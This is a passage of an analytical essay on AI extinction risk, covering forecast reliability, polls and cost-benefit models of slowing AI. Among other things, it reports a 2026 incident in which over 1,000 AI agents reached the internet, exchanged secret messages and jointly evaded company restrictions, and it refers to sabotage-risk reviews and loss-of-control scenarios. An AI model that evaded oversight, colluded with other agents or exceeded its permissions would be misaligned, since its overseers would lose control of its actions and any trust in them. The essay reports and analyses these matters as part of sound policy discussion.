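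The evaluators were judging the models that existed in July, whereas the forecasters were mostly thinking about systems that nobody has built. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. If that annual chance stays the same, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is about 0.1%. If it doubles every year, it reaches about 5% in the tenth year, and the ten-year chance is about 10%. An evaluator who called this year's risk low would be correct in both cases.

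A low risk rating based on limited capabilities also stops being valid as capabilities grow. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) likewise found little risk from two older Claude models, partly because their capabilities were limited. Anthropic has since raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

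The pace of AI development also matters. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes an independent analysis that found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

None of this shows that future risk is high, because safeguards could improve along with the models. But METR's verdict can't show that people who fear future systems are overreacting, just as a forecast for 2100 can't show that the current Claude is dangerous. The blogger titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply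 only to the technology that caused those deaths.

### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not act on any of these forecasts. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count similar past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. She can also calculate from a theory. Astronomers do this for asteroids, using thousands of observed small impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Otherwise she has to rely on her own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

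They add that we can't judge from a forecaster's record whether to trust her about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything they predict. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true chance of extinction is one in a million, the second forecaster overstates it 10,000-fold. Yet on a standard scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to tell confidently which forecaster is better. The number is so large partly because the two predict different events. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, which is still far more than any forecaster answers.

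Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to err on the high side. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are reasons why forecasters might err in the other direction, but find them less persuasive and set them aside. In their view, those who want to restrict people's freedom must justify their numbers. Sachs's principle would put the burden on the AI companies instead.

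Molly Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied with a defence of forecasting in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. Hickman argues that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can check who has predicted AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting AI progress, but they doubt that skill at it carries over to forecasting extinction.

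People who consider this fear probability neglect would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts, if they trusted either group. The record since 2022 gives some reason to doubt that preference. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters in the tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to advances in AI that then occurred, while the experts gave 24.6%. This is weak evidence about extinction, since someone who gave high probabilities to everything would also do well on a list of things that happened. Still, people who expect slow progress have a reason to expect little danger from AI, so if they underestimate progress, they could also underestimate the danger.

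A commenter on the essay objected that the uncertainty also undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know. Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would reduce the risk, and an overall probability of doom doesn't provide this. Nordhaus had made much the same complaint about Weitzman's theorem.

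The essay's strongest argument is against treating 3% or 5% as a measurement. It gives less support to an accusation of neglect, which requires a known, low probability. If the forecasts are worthless, nobody can say that the public's concern is out of proportion to the odds, and the problem is one of Knightian uncertainty. The evidence has not improved much since 2024. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months.

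### Would people worry less if the odds were lower?

Concern about an AI catastrophe is widespread. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Two weeks earlier, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had reported a lower figure.

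These answers don't show whether anyone is neglecting probability. A woman who thinks the chance of extinction is 2% can sensibly say that she is very concerned, and so can one who thinks it is 40%. If the first would say the same at 0.001%, she may be neglecting the odds, but the pollsters didn't ask. They also didn't ask how much either woman would give up to reduce the risk, and her estimate of the probability ought to affect that answer.

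Other answers suggest that people distinguish among AI risks and possible responses. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. People gripped by a single terrible image might be expected to choose the most drastic option, but moderate-sounding middle answers also tend to attract respondents.

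Politics also seems to matter. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. Kahan and colleagues, who emphasize worldviews, would expect a divide like this. It is harder to explain by the vividness of the outcome alone, because extinction is as vivid for conservatives as for liberals.

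Some advocates of precaution make their case depend on a probability. The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* calls for precautions if there is "even a 1% chance" of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive. The argument would not apply if the chance were one in a billion, so it does take probability into account. But it gives the same general advice at 1% and at 50%, which leaves readers to decide how much precaution each figure justifies.

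### Experiments on AI warnings

Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* say that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts society from present problems such as discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this common complaint about warnings of extinction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In online experiments with 10,800 people in all, they showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried more about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about extinction.

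That ranking is some evidence against the view that people focus on the worst case and ignore everything else. People may consider lost jobs much more likely than extinction, which would mean they are paying attention to probability. Or they may find job losses easier to picture. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and argue that extinction is a poor theme for mobilising the public. They report that concern rises more when messages describe threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between extinction stories and their own lives. The researchers work for advocacy and communications organisations that want to know which messages succeed. However,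 a message can fail to mobilise someone who is already frightened.

Neither experiment varied the stated probability of a catastrophe, so neither tests the second condition. Researchers could test it by adapting Sunstein's arsenic study. They would give the chance of an AI catastrophe as either 0.1% or 10%, describe the catastrophe in plain or vivid terms, and ask how long a delay in AI's benefits participants would accept to remove the danger. The results would be harder to interpret than those for arsenic, because participants who know that experts disagree about the probability could sensibly disregard the stated number.

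### A disaster nobody remembers

People could also make the opposite error and underrate the risk. Wiener's account of neglected rare catastrophes predicts this, because no AI system has killed a tenth of humanity and people have no memory of such a disaster to draw on. Estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel offer some support. Its members estimated the chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, but 35% among the general public.

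The public could be right and the experts wrong. The comparison also concerns a far smaller event than extinction, and people may judge the two differently. For decades, films and novels have depicted machines destroying humanity, so people may think of that outcome more easily than a failure of the power grid, although the forecasters considered errors in critical infrastructure among the most likely events.

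Real examples of AI misbehavior have begun to appear in the news. Quinnipiac's poll followed warnings about rogue AI agents, and Cotra mentions a wave of misalignment incidents that led some researchers and industry leaders to call for a slower pace. Because such incidents are easy to recall, they could make people overestimate the chance of extinction, but they could also reassure people, since everyone survived. Forecasters on the institute's panel disagreed about how smaller disasters would affect the risk itself. Some expected them to prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and others thought rapid progress would leave too little time for that.

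## What do cost-benefit calculations say about slowing AI?

A cost-benefit analysis of slowing AI has to count the risks of delay as well as the risks of haste, just as an opponent of nuclear power has to count the harm from burning more coal. A few economists and philosophers have tried to do this with explicit models. The highest extinction risk worth accepting under these models ranges from zero to almost 100%, depending largely on assumptions about how AI would benefit survivors and how much those benefits are worth.

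### The risks of haste and the risks of delay

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) describes two ways fast development could end in disaster. The first is misuse, such as someone using AI to design a virus deadlier than Ebola that causes no symptoms for three months. Jones thinks the world has coped with nuclear weapons because so few people have them, which would not be true of a widely available AI. The second is that people lose control of systems more capable than they are. Both are thought experiments, and they don't show how likely either disaster is. Jones argues more convincingly that we should expect companies to move too fast, because they are racing one another and do not bear the risks they impose on everyone else.

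The clearest harm from delaying AI is lost lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. New treatments would still need long clinical trials, but postponing the AI by a year would also postpone the trials and the cures by a year. The argument is weaker if AI can't do what Bostrom hopes, or if narrower AI tools could achieve much of it without the danger.

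Delay might also let a less careful developer take the lead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from judgement rather than measurement that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that both sides have agreed to. In the model, the time a rival would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to just under six after two years, so cheating becomes more tempting as the pause goes on. However, losing the lead makes the world less safe only if the rival is less careful.

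A pause could also concentrate power. If it exempted national security, AI work would move from companies to the military, where Bostrom expects less openness and a greater risk of a coup. Enforcing a worldwide pause might require a powerful surveillance system. But fast development could concentrate power too, as a commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The first people to control a superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else permanently.

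McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, notes that superintelligence could protect people against other threats, such as engineered organisms, so delaying it could leave them exposed for longer. On this view, delay tends to reduce the total risk of extinction if AI accounts for a large share of it, and to increase the total if AI's share is small. McAleese and Bostrom also worry about an "overhang", in which hardware keeps improving during a pause and AI then advances suddenly when the pause ends.

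The same growth in computing power could make a delay safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that a laboratory's computing power quadruples each year. A laboratory that starts a year late can then repeat its original research programme with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety research. The extra hardware is useful if someone limits how fast the laboratory goes after the pause, and dangerous if no one does.

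Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He calls them "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities and little evidence. They also don't all apply to the same policy. If a company pauses to run more tests while it is ahead, the pause needs no surveillance and ends when a competitor catches up. A treaty with inspections could cover rivals and armies, but it might be harder to end.

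### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. In his first model, each year of use raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of extinction. Jones compares the two by valuing a year of life at $250,000 (a $10 million life divided by 40 remaining years), or about six times an average American's annual consumption.

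For each future year, another year of AI therefore offers a gain worth 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss worth 1% × 6 = 6%. The gain is larger, so society should start using AI. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive, so the value of a year of life rises above six years' consumption. When it reaches ten years' consumption, the expected loss is also 10%, and society should stop.

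How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter γ (gamma). If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when γ is 1 (called log utility), a quarter when γ is 2, and an eighth when γ is 3. In the table, c is consumption as a multiple of today's.

| γ | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Consumption when society stops | Years of use | Total risk accepted |
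|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, society accepts a one in three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in living standards. With γ = 2, the value Weitzman preferred in his work on climate change, society stops using the AI after consumption has risen by 57%. The log utility result is also sensitive to the assumed risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss from the first year is 12%, and society should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

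Jones's second model treats extinction as a single gamble. If society survives, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. The highest extinction risk society should accept is 35% when γ is close to 1, 4.9% when γ is 2 and 1.9% when γ is 3. (In his 2025 talk, Jones summarised the last two as "2% or less", which is right only for γ = 3.) Even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich at once would justify a risk of only 7.1% when γ is 2 and 2.6% when γ is 3, because there is a limit to how much good consumption can do when γ is above 1. With log utility there is no such limit, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

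If AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, Jones finds that the acceptable risk rises to 29% for γ = 2 and 26.5% for γ = 3. Longer life alone accounts for most of this. Jones discounts future welfare by a net 1% a year, and a 1% death rate reduces it by another 1%, so the present value of future life is 1/0.02 = 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015 ≈ 67 years. The gamble is then worth taking if the chance of losing everything is below 1 − 50/67 ≈ 25%, even if consumption doesn't rise.

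A risk of death is much easier to accept in exchange for longer life than for more consumption, because longer life does not have the same diminishing returns. The acceptable risk then depends on how much longer people would live. If AI cut the death rate by a tenth instead of a half, Jones's formula would give an acceptable risk of about 7% for γ = 3.

In both models, society can use the technology now or not use it. Neither model includes the option that matters most for slowing AI, which is to wait for a safer version. Jones acknowledges that waiting might be better while the risk is still falling.

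### How much should society spend on safety?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much making it safer would be worth. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States ($85,000). If the danger comes within the next 20 years, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP every year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up almost 4% of GDP in response to a 0.3% risk of death.

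The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main scenario, the risk is 1%, no amount of spending can remove more than half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The model gives an optimal budget of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with varying assumptions. The optimal budget was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly when the risk was low or hard to reduce. These calculations place no value on future generations.

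These percentages look too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person, and in the model it reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The equation seems to include only one year's spending, although the programme lasts ten years.

Jones's simpler argument still holds. He says spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. That is about $300 for each American, so the spending would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of death by 0.003 percentage points, or about one part in 330 of a 1% risk. To be worthwhile, spending 1% of GDP every year for a decade would have to cut the risk by about 0.085 points, which is plausible but far from obvious. Counting lives in other countries would lower both thresholds. Jones says the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Stanford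 Graduate School of Business, 2026).

A government could accept all of this without wanting to slow AI, since it can pay for safety research while companies develop AI at full speed. It could also impose a pause that produced no safety research. The pandemic is an awkward comparison for research spending because most of what Americans "spent" was lost economic activity, which is more like the cost of slowing AI than the cost of a research programme.

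### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom's paper is about when to launch superintelligence. He compares launching it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and counts only the interests of people now alive. Suppose they have L years left on average without superintelligence and M years if they survive its launch, and that the launch has a chance x of killing everyone immediately. Their expected remaining life after a launch is (1 − x)M. Launching therefore lengthens their lives on average if (1 − x)M > L, or equivalently if x < 1 − L/M.

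Bostrom sets L at 40 years, roughly the average life expectancy minus the average age. For M, he supposes that medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate they would live another 1,400 years on average. The acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The 97% comes from comparing a launch now with no launch ever. If safety research is making AI less dangerous, people may do better to wait. During a year's wait, some people die and miss the chance of a very long life, but the launch becomes safer for everyone else. Bostrom's formula balances these effects and gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile. The first four columns below apply the formula with his figures.

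| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Launch threshold if 0.8% of people die each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 40% |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 0.3% |

A short wait is enough when safety improves quickly. The longest waits make sense when it improves at a moderate rate. If it barely improves, waiting achieves little, and people should accept even a high risk immediately, unless it is extreme.

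The last column corrects an assumption that favours launching early. Bostrom gives people an average of 40 more years to live by assuming that one in 40, or 2.5%, die every year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so about a third as many would die in the first years of a delay as the formula assumes. If the risk falls by 10% a year, using the real death rate lowers the risk at which people should launch from 19% to about 6%. The correction matters less for long delays, because the people now alive will be older by then and more of them will die each year.

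Discounting future years also strengthens the case for caution, since most of the benefit lies centuries away. At 3% a year, 40 years of life count as 18 and 1,400 years count as 33, so the acceptable risk in the now-or-never case falls from 97% to 44%. But if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, discounting can be a reason to launch sooner.

Bostrom bases his practical advice on a more elaborate version, in which safety research speeds up once the finished system exists and researchers can study it directly. He expects a few weeks or months of very fast progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then a slowdown. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

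The plan depends on the system being reasonably safe before anyone deploys it. Gan distinguishes the danger of using a model from the danger of creating a stronger one whose properties are still unknown, and a pause at the end comes too late to prevent the second danger. The plan also depends on the leading developer having time to spare. Bostrom himself says it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months.

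### What a delay can buy

Bostrom's results depend heavily on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Gan builds a model around this unknown rate, covering the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. If development continues at full speed, the period lasts 18 months and there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Both numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgements.

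Gan asks whether a regulator could limit the monthly risk to about 1% without delaying any stage by more than a year. The laboratory would first put all its computing power into safety research, then repeat its original development path while continuing some of that research. Even if safety research were only just productive enough for this plan to work, the total risk would fall from 75% to 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

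Meeting the limit requires safety research to halve the danger almost six times. That takes at least 17 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety research, if the research is as productive as Gan assumes. If the research is less than 57% as productive, meeting the limit takes more than the 30 months available (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay), and no policy can satisfy both conditions. A regulator who wanted to promise both would need evidence of how productive safety research is, and that evidence does not yet exist.

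Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study another benefit of going slowly, the chance to learn whether the technology is dangerous. In their model, a company can learn by expanding its technology or by waiting, but it can't reverse an expansion, so going slowly has option value. They prove that a regulator who doesn't know how the company learns gets the best guaranteed result from a speed limit that changes as evidence arrives. The regulator applies worst-case reasoning to what the company might know, not to what AI might do, and so doesn't ignore large benefits as maximin tends to. But the regulator still needs estimates of the harms and benefits to set the limit, and the model has only one company, so it leaves out the risk that a rival overtakes a company that slows down.

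### The objections to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's decision to count only people now alive. Bostrom became known partly for arguing that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important because an enormous number of people could live in the future, and his new paper cites his 2003 finding that this view could justify very long delays. Häggström thinks the restriction lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then disown it as a mere exercise.

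Including future people can reverse the result. Suppose that, with or without superintelligence, humanity would otherwise last for another thousand generations of the present size, with each person living 100 years. Extinction would then also prevent 100,000 years of future people's lives for every person now alive. The acceptable risk falls from 97% to 1,360/101,400, or about 1.3%.

Jones found an exception. If superintelligence would also lengthen the lives of everyone born later, giving more weight to the future can make people accept more risk. In one of his examples, they accept a risk of about 91% even when γ is 3. That result again assumes that superintelligence must be launched now or never. If future people could have the same long lives after a 20-year delay, they would lose very little and gain a great deal from a safer launch.

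In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as the whole truth. He considers it one reasonable part of ethics and thinks governments come closer to it than to equal concern for everyone who might ever live. He is probably right about governments, but as another commenter objected, caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

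The calculation also ignores much of what present people want. Jan Kulveit, a critic in the same discussion, mentioned happy lives for their children, the survival of the world, and a world they can understand. Bostrom considered concern for relatives but argued that people's love for their children and their love for their parents are reasons for opposite choices and roughly cancel out. That argument doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue. His method treats a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people as equally bad, because the average loss of life is the same. Jones admits that his own models share this feature and that many people would judge extinction worse.

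Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. The omission is a serious problem for a cost-benefit argument, because the method normally takes its values from what people would pay or accept, whereas Bostrom derives his from life expectancy. A vote would at least show whether people want superintelligence built despite the risk. It would not settle everything, since the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy, and the majority could outvote either group.

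Finally, the result depends on the assumed life extension. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people have left, the acceptable risk of immediate death would be 33%. If it had just a 1% chance of delivering 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing, average remaining life would still rise from 40 years to nearly 54, and the acceptable risk would be 25%. An unlikely but enormous benefit dominates this calculation, just as an unlikely but enormous loss dominates the arguments for putting extinction above everything else. Anyone who rejects one argument as a version of Pascal's wager should be suspicious of the other.

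Critics also complained that Bostrom treats other routes to longer life as a side issue. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, because fewer people would die in the meantime, but noted that such progress has been slow.

### Discipline or false precision?

| Result | Changed assumption | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Jones: accept a 33% risk with log utility | Yearly risk is 2%, not 1% | Don't use the AI |
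| Jones: accept 1.9% when γ is 3 | AI halves the death rate | Accept 26.5% |
| Jones: spend 15.8% of GDP a year on safety | Risk is 0.1%, not 1% | Spend nothing |
| Bostrom: accept 97% | People can wait, and the risk falls by half each year | Launch at 3.4% |
| Bostrom: accept 97% | A thousand future generations count | Accept about 1.3% |
| Gan: cut the risk from 75% to 8% | Safety research is half as productive as assumed | No policy meets both conditions |

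Someone who already favoured haste or caution could find a row that supports their view. Jones says he is not trying to give an exact answer, and Bostrom, in an online preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, advises readers against "fixating too much" on the numbers. But 97% is easier to remember than the assumptions behind it, and Häggström's fear that policymakers will take it literally is reasonable.

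The models still rule out some common arguments. Extra wealth alone justifies a 10% risk of extinction only if additional consumption loses its value unusually slowly as people get richer. Anyone who considers all risk unacceptable has to explain why the people who would die during a delay don't count. Defending or rejecting a delay also requires some view of how much safer it would make AI.

That last question suggests a simpler calculation, without γ or a lifespan of 1,400 years. About 0.8% of people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would have saved all of them. Delaying it by a year then saves more of the people now alive than it loses only if the delay lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. On the AI experts' median estimate of 3% by 2100, the delay would have to remove more than a quarter of the risk. On the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%,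 even removing all of the risk would not be enough. But if superintelligence would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold falls to 0.08 points, and removing about a fifth of the superforecasters' risk would be enough. Any danger that the delay itself creates, such as a careless rival taking the lead, raises the threshold.

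## Does the case for precaution against catastrophe extend to slowing AI?

Both sides of the AI debate can quote Sunstein's 2024 article on Knightian uncertainty. He warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". But he also argues that a possible catastrophe of unknown probability justifies strong protective measures when it would be imprudent to "wait and learn", and his examples include AI, pandemics and climate change.

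The two statements are compatible if measures can be strong without eliminating the worst case, but he doesn't say which measures he means. His only calculation that mentions AI is an easy break-even case, in which a technology's benefits exceed its costs even on the lowest estimate. He doesn't think anyone can do the same calculation for AI as a whole. He asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that we could find out from either past frequencies or Bayesian reasoning.

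History is not much help either. Optimists point out that earlier technologies did not cause horrific harm. Sunstein uses this reasoning as an example of trusting the past more than its record deserves, a habit the economist John Maynard Keynes thought ridiculous under real uncertainty. But Sunstein also says that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, which Gardiner and Elster offered as cases for maximin, now "look badly out of date" as examples. He takes this as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies.

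Critics of regulation mostly use Sunstein's earlier work. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has cited his writing on fear in arguing against precautionary rules for new technology. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, also cite *Laws of Fear*, but they argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI, even before scientists agree on the risk. They reason that the chance of AI causing human extinction is unknown but not zero, that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and that the right to life obliges governments to protect people from threats.

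The precautionary principle adds less to this argument than it seems to. The article's abstract gives something close to the weak form in the Rio Declaration, which removes an objection to regulating but doesn't require anyone to regulate. The duty therefore has to come from the right to life, which patients who would survive if AI produced new medicines sooner also have. Elsewhere the article describes the principle as calling for "extreme caution" when the probability of serious harm is unclear, much closer to the version Sunstein attacks. Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Even if they are right about the law, a government might satisfy the duty by requiring safety tests, without slowing AI much.

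### Do Gardiner's conditions hold?

Gardiner would guard against the worst case if the threat is realistic, nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about the gains they give up.

Supporters of precaution can now point to real failures of control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an incident that became public in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident gives the threat a precedent, which is one of Resnik's tests of whether a threat is realistic. But the precedent is for agents evading a company's controls, not for agents surviving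 a determined effort to shut them down or killing anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development, but their argument that extinction forecasts are worthless helps to satisfy the condition about probabilities. People who trust the forecasts face bounded uncertainty, because the median estimates of the chance of extinction range from about 0.4% to 5%. Some advocates of restrictions don't rely on missing probabilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, call even a 10% chance of extinction "unacceptable". They point out that governments adopt strict rules against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. A 0.05% chance of 4,000 deaths would fit that description. Its expected loss is two deaths, compared with about 800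 million for a 10% chance of extinction. This argument from expected value would still have force if the chance were far below 10%, but it leaves out the cost of the precautions.

Gardiner's principle requires comparing the worst outcomes of all the options, so it is not enough to show that extinction is unacceptable. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty could open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course opens more. Its members would also disrupt forbidden projects if necessary, which might start a war between nuclear powers. Most people would still rank extinction as worse than either outcome, but a delay can also end in extinction if someone builds a dangerous superintelligence afterward.

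The hardest condition to meet is caring little about the forgone gains, and whether it is met depends largely on the length of the delay. About 31 million people die every six months. If superintelligence would have saved a tenth of them, a six-month delay would lead to about 3 million deaths that could have been prevented. A person choosing for the whole world without knowing her own place in it, as in Rawls's thought experiment, would face a 0.04% chance of being one of those who die. If AI would raise economic growth from 2% a year to 10%, as Jones supposes, the delay would also leave people about 4% poorer than without it. She might well care little about the lost income, but it is harder to say that about the deaths, though a 0.04% chance of dying is much smaller than many estimates of the chance of extinction.

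Now suppose that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, but governments delay it until 2040. About 740 million people would die in those 12 years, including 74 million whom AI would have saved on the same assumption. By 2040, people would be less than half as rich as they would have been with fast growth. That would matter to people in extreme poverty, even if someone comfortable in a rich country might not mind. These figures overstate the loss if existing AI stays in use and keeps improving slowly, but the loss would still be significant.

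A permanent ban gives up the gains for good. Doubts about whether those gains will come depend on probabilities, as Clarke objected about modified crops. A supporter of a ban might argue instead that narrower AI could provide most of the benefits, so people would lose little by giving up the dangerous kind. But nobody knows how much narrower systems could achieve.

Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't clearly support any of these policies. A short delay gives up little but leaves extinction possible afterwards. A permanent ban would eliminate the worst case if everyone obeyed it, but it would mean giving up benefits that most people would care about a great deal. Supporters of a temporary delay have to show that the extra time would make AI safer.

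### What would people learn during a delay?

Sunstein uses "wait and learn" to mean postponing regulation while evidence accumulates. People who want to slow AI would rather postpone the technology. Option value can favour either delay, depending on which would be harder to reverse if it proved mistaken.

Extinction and a permanent loss of control are irreversible. So are the deaths of people whom AI would have saved, although everyone who survives the delay can still have the new medicines. Scher and colleagues warn that the spread of AI hardware, or rapid feedback in AI research, could make a halt impossible to verify. A government that waits for better evidence may then find that it can no longer stop. But Scher and colleagues concede that under the agreement they propose, the United States would lose its technological lead, which it might never regain. A national ban is easier to undo,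 since a later Congress can repeal even a "permanent" one.

The larger the risk from AI, the smaller the share of it a year's delay must remove to break even. If the risk is 5%, the AI researchers' median estimate, then lowering it by the 0.8 percentage points calculated earlier means using the year to find and fix about one in six of the designs that would have proved fatal (0.8 ÷ 5 = 16%). If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, fixing about one in 60 is enough.

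Scher and colleagues expect much tougher problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, researchers who study weaker systems during a halt may never encounter those problems, so a pause of a few months may not help much. The same concern is a reason not to press ahead and learn from experience, since a failure might be fatal. Developing AI slowly, with long intervals between generations, would give researchers newer systems and more time to study them, but it would keep some of the risk that a halt would avoid.

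A government can also prepare for a possible slowdown without delaying anything now. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own. Its evaluators could ask companies for figures on work that no human has reviewed. The government would also support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. These measures would make a later slowdown better informed and easier to enforce.

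### Bans, approvals and speed limits

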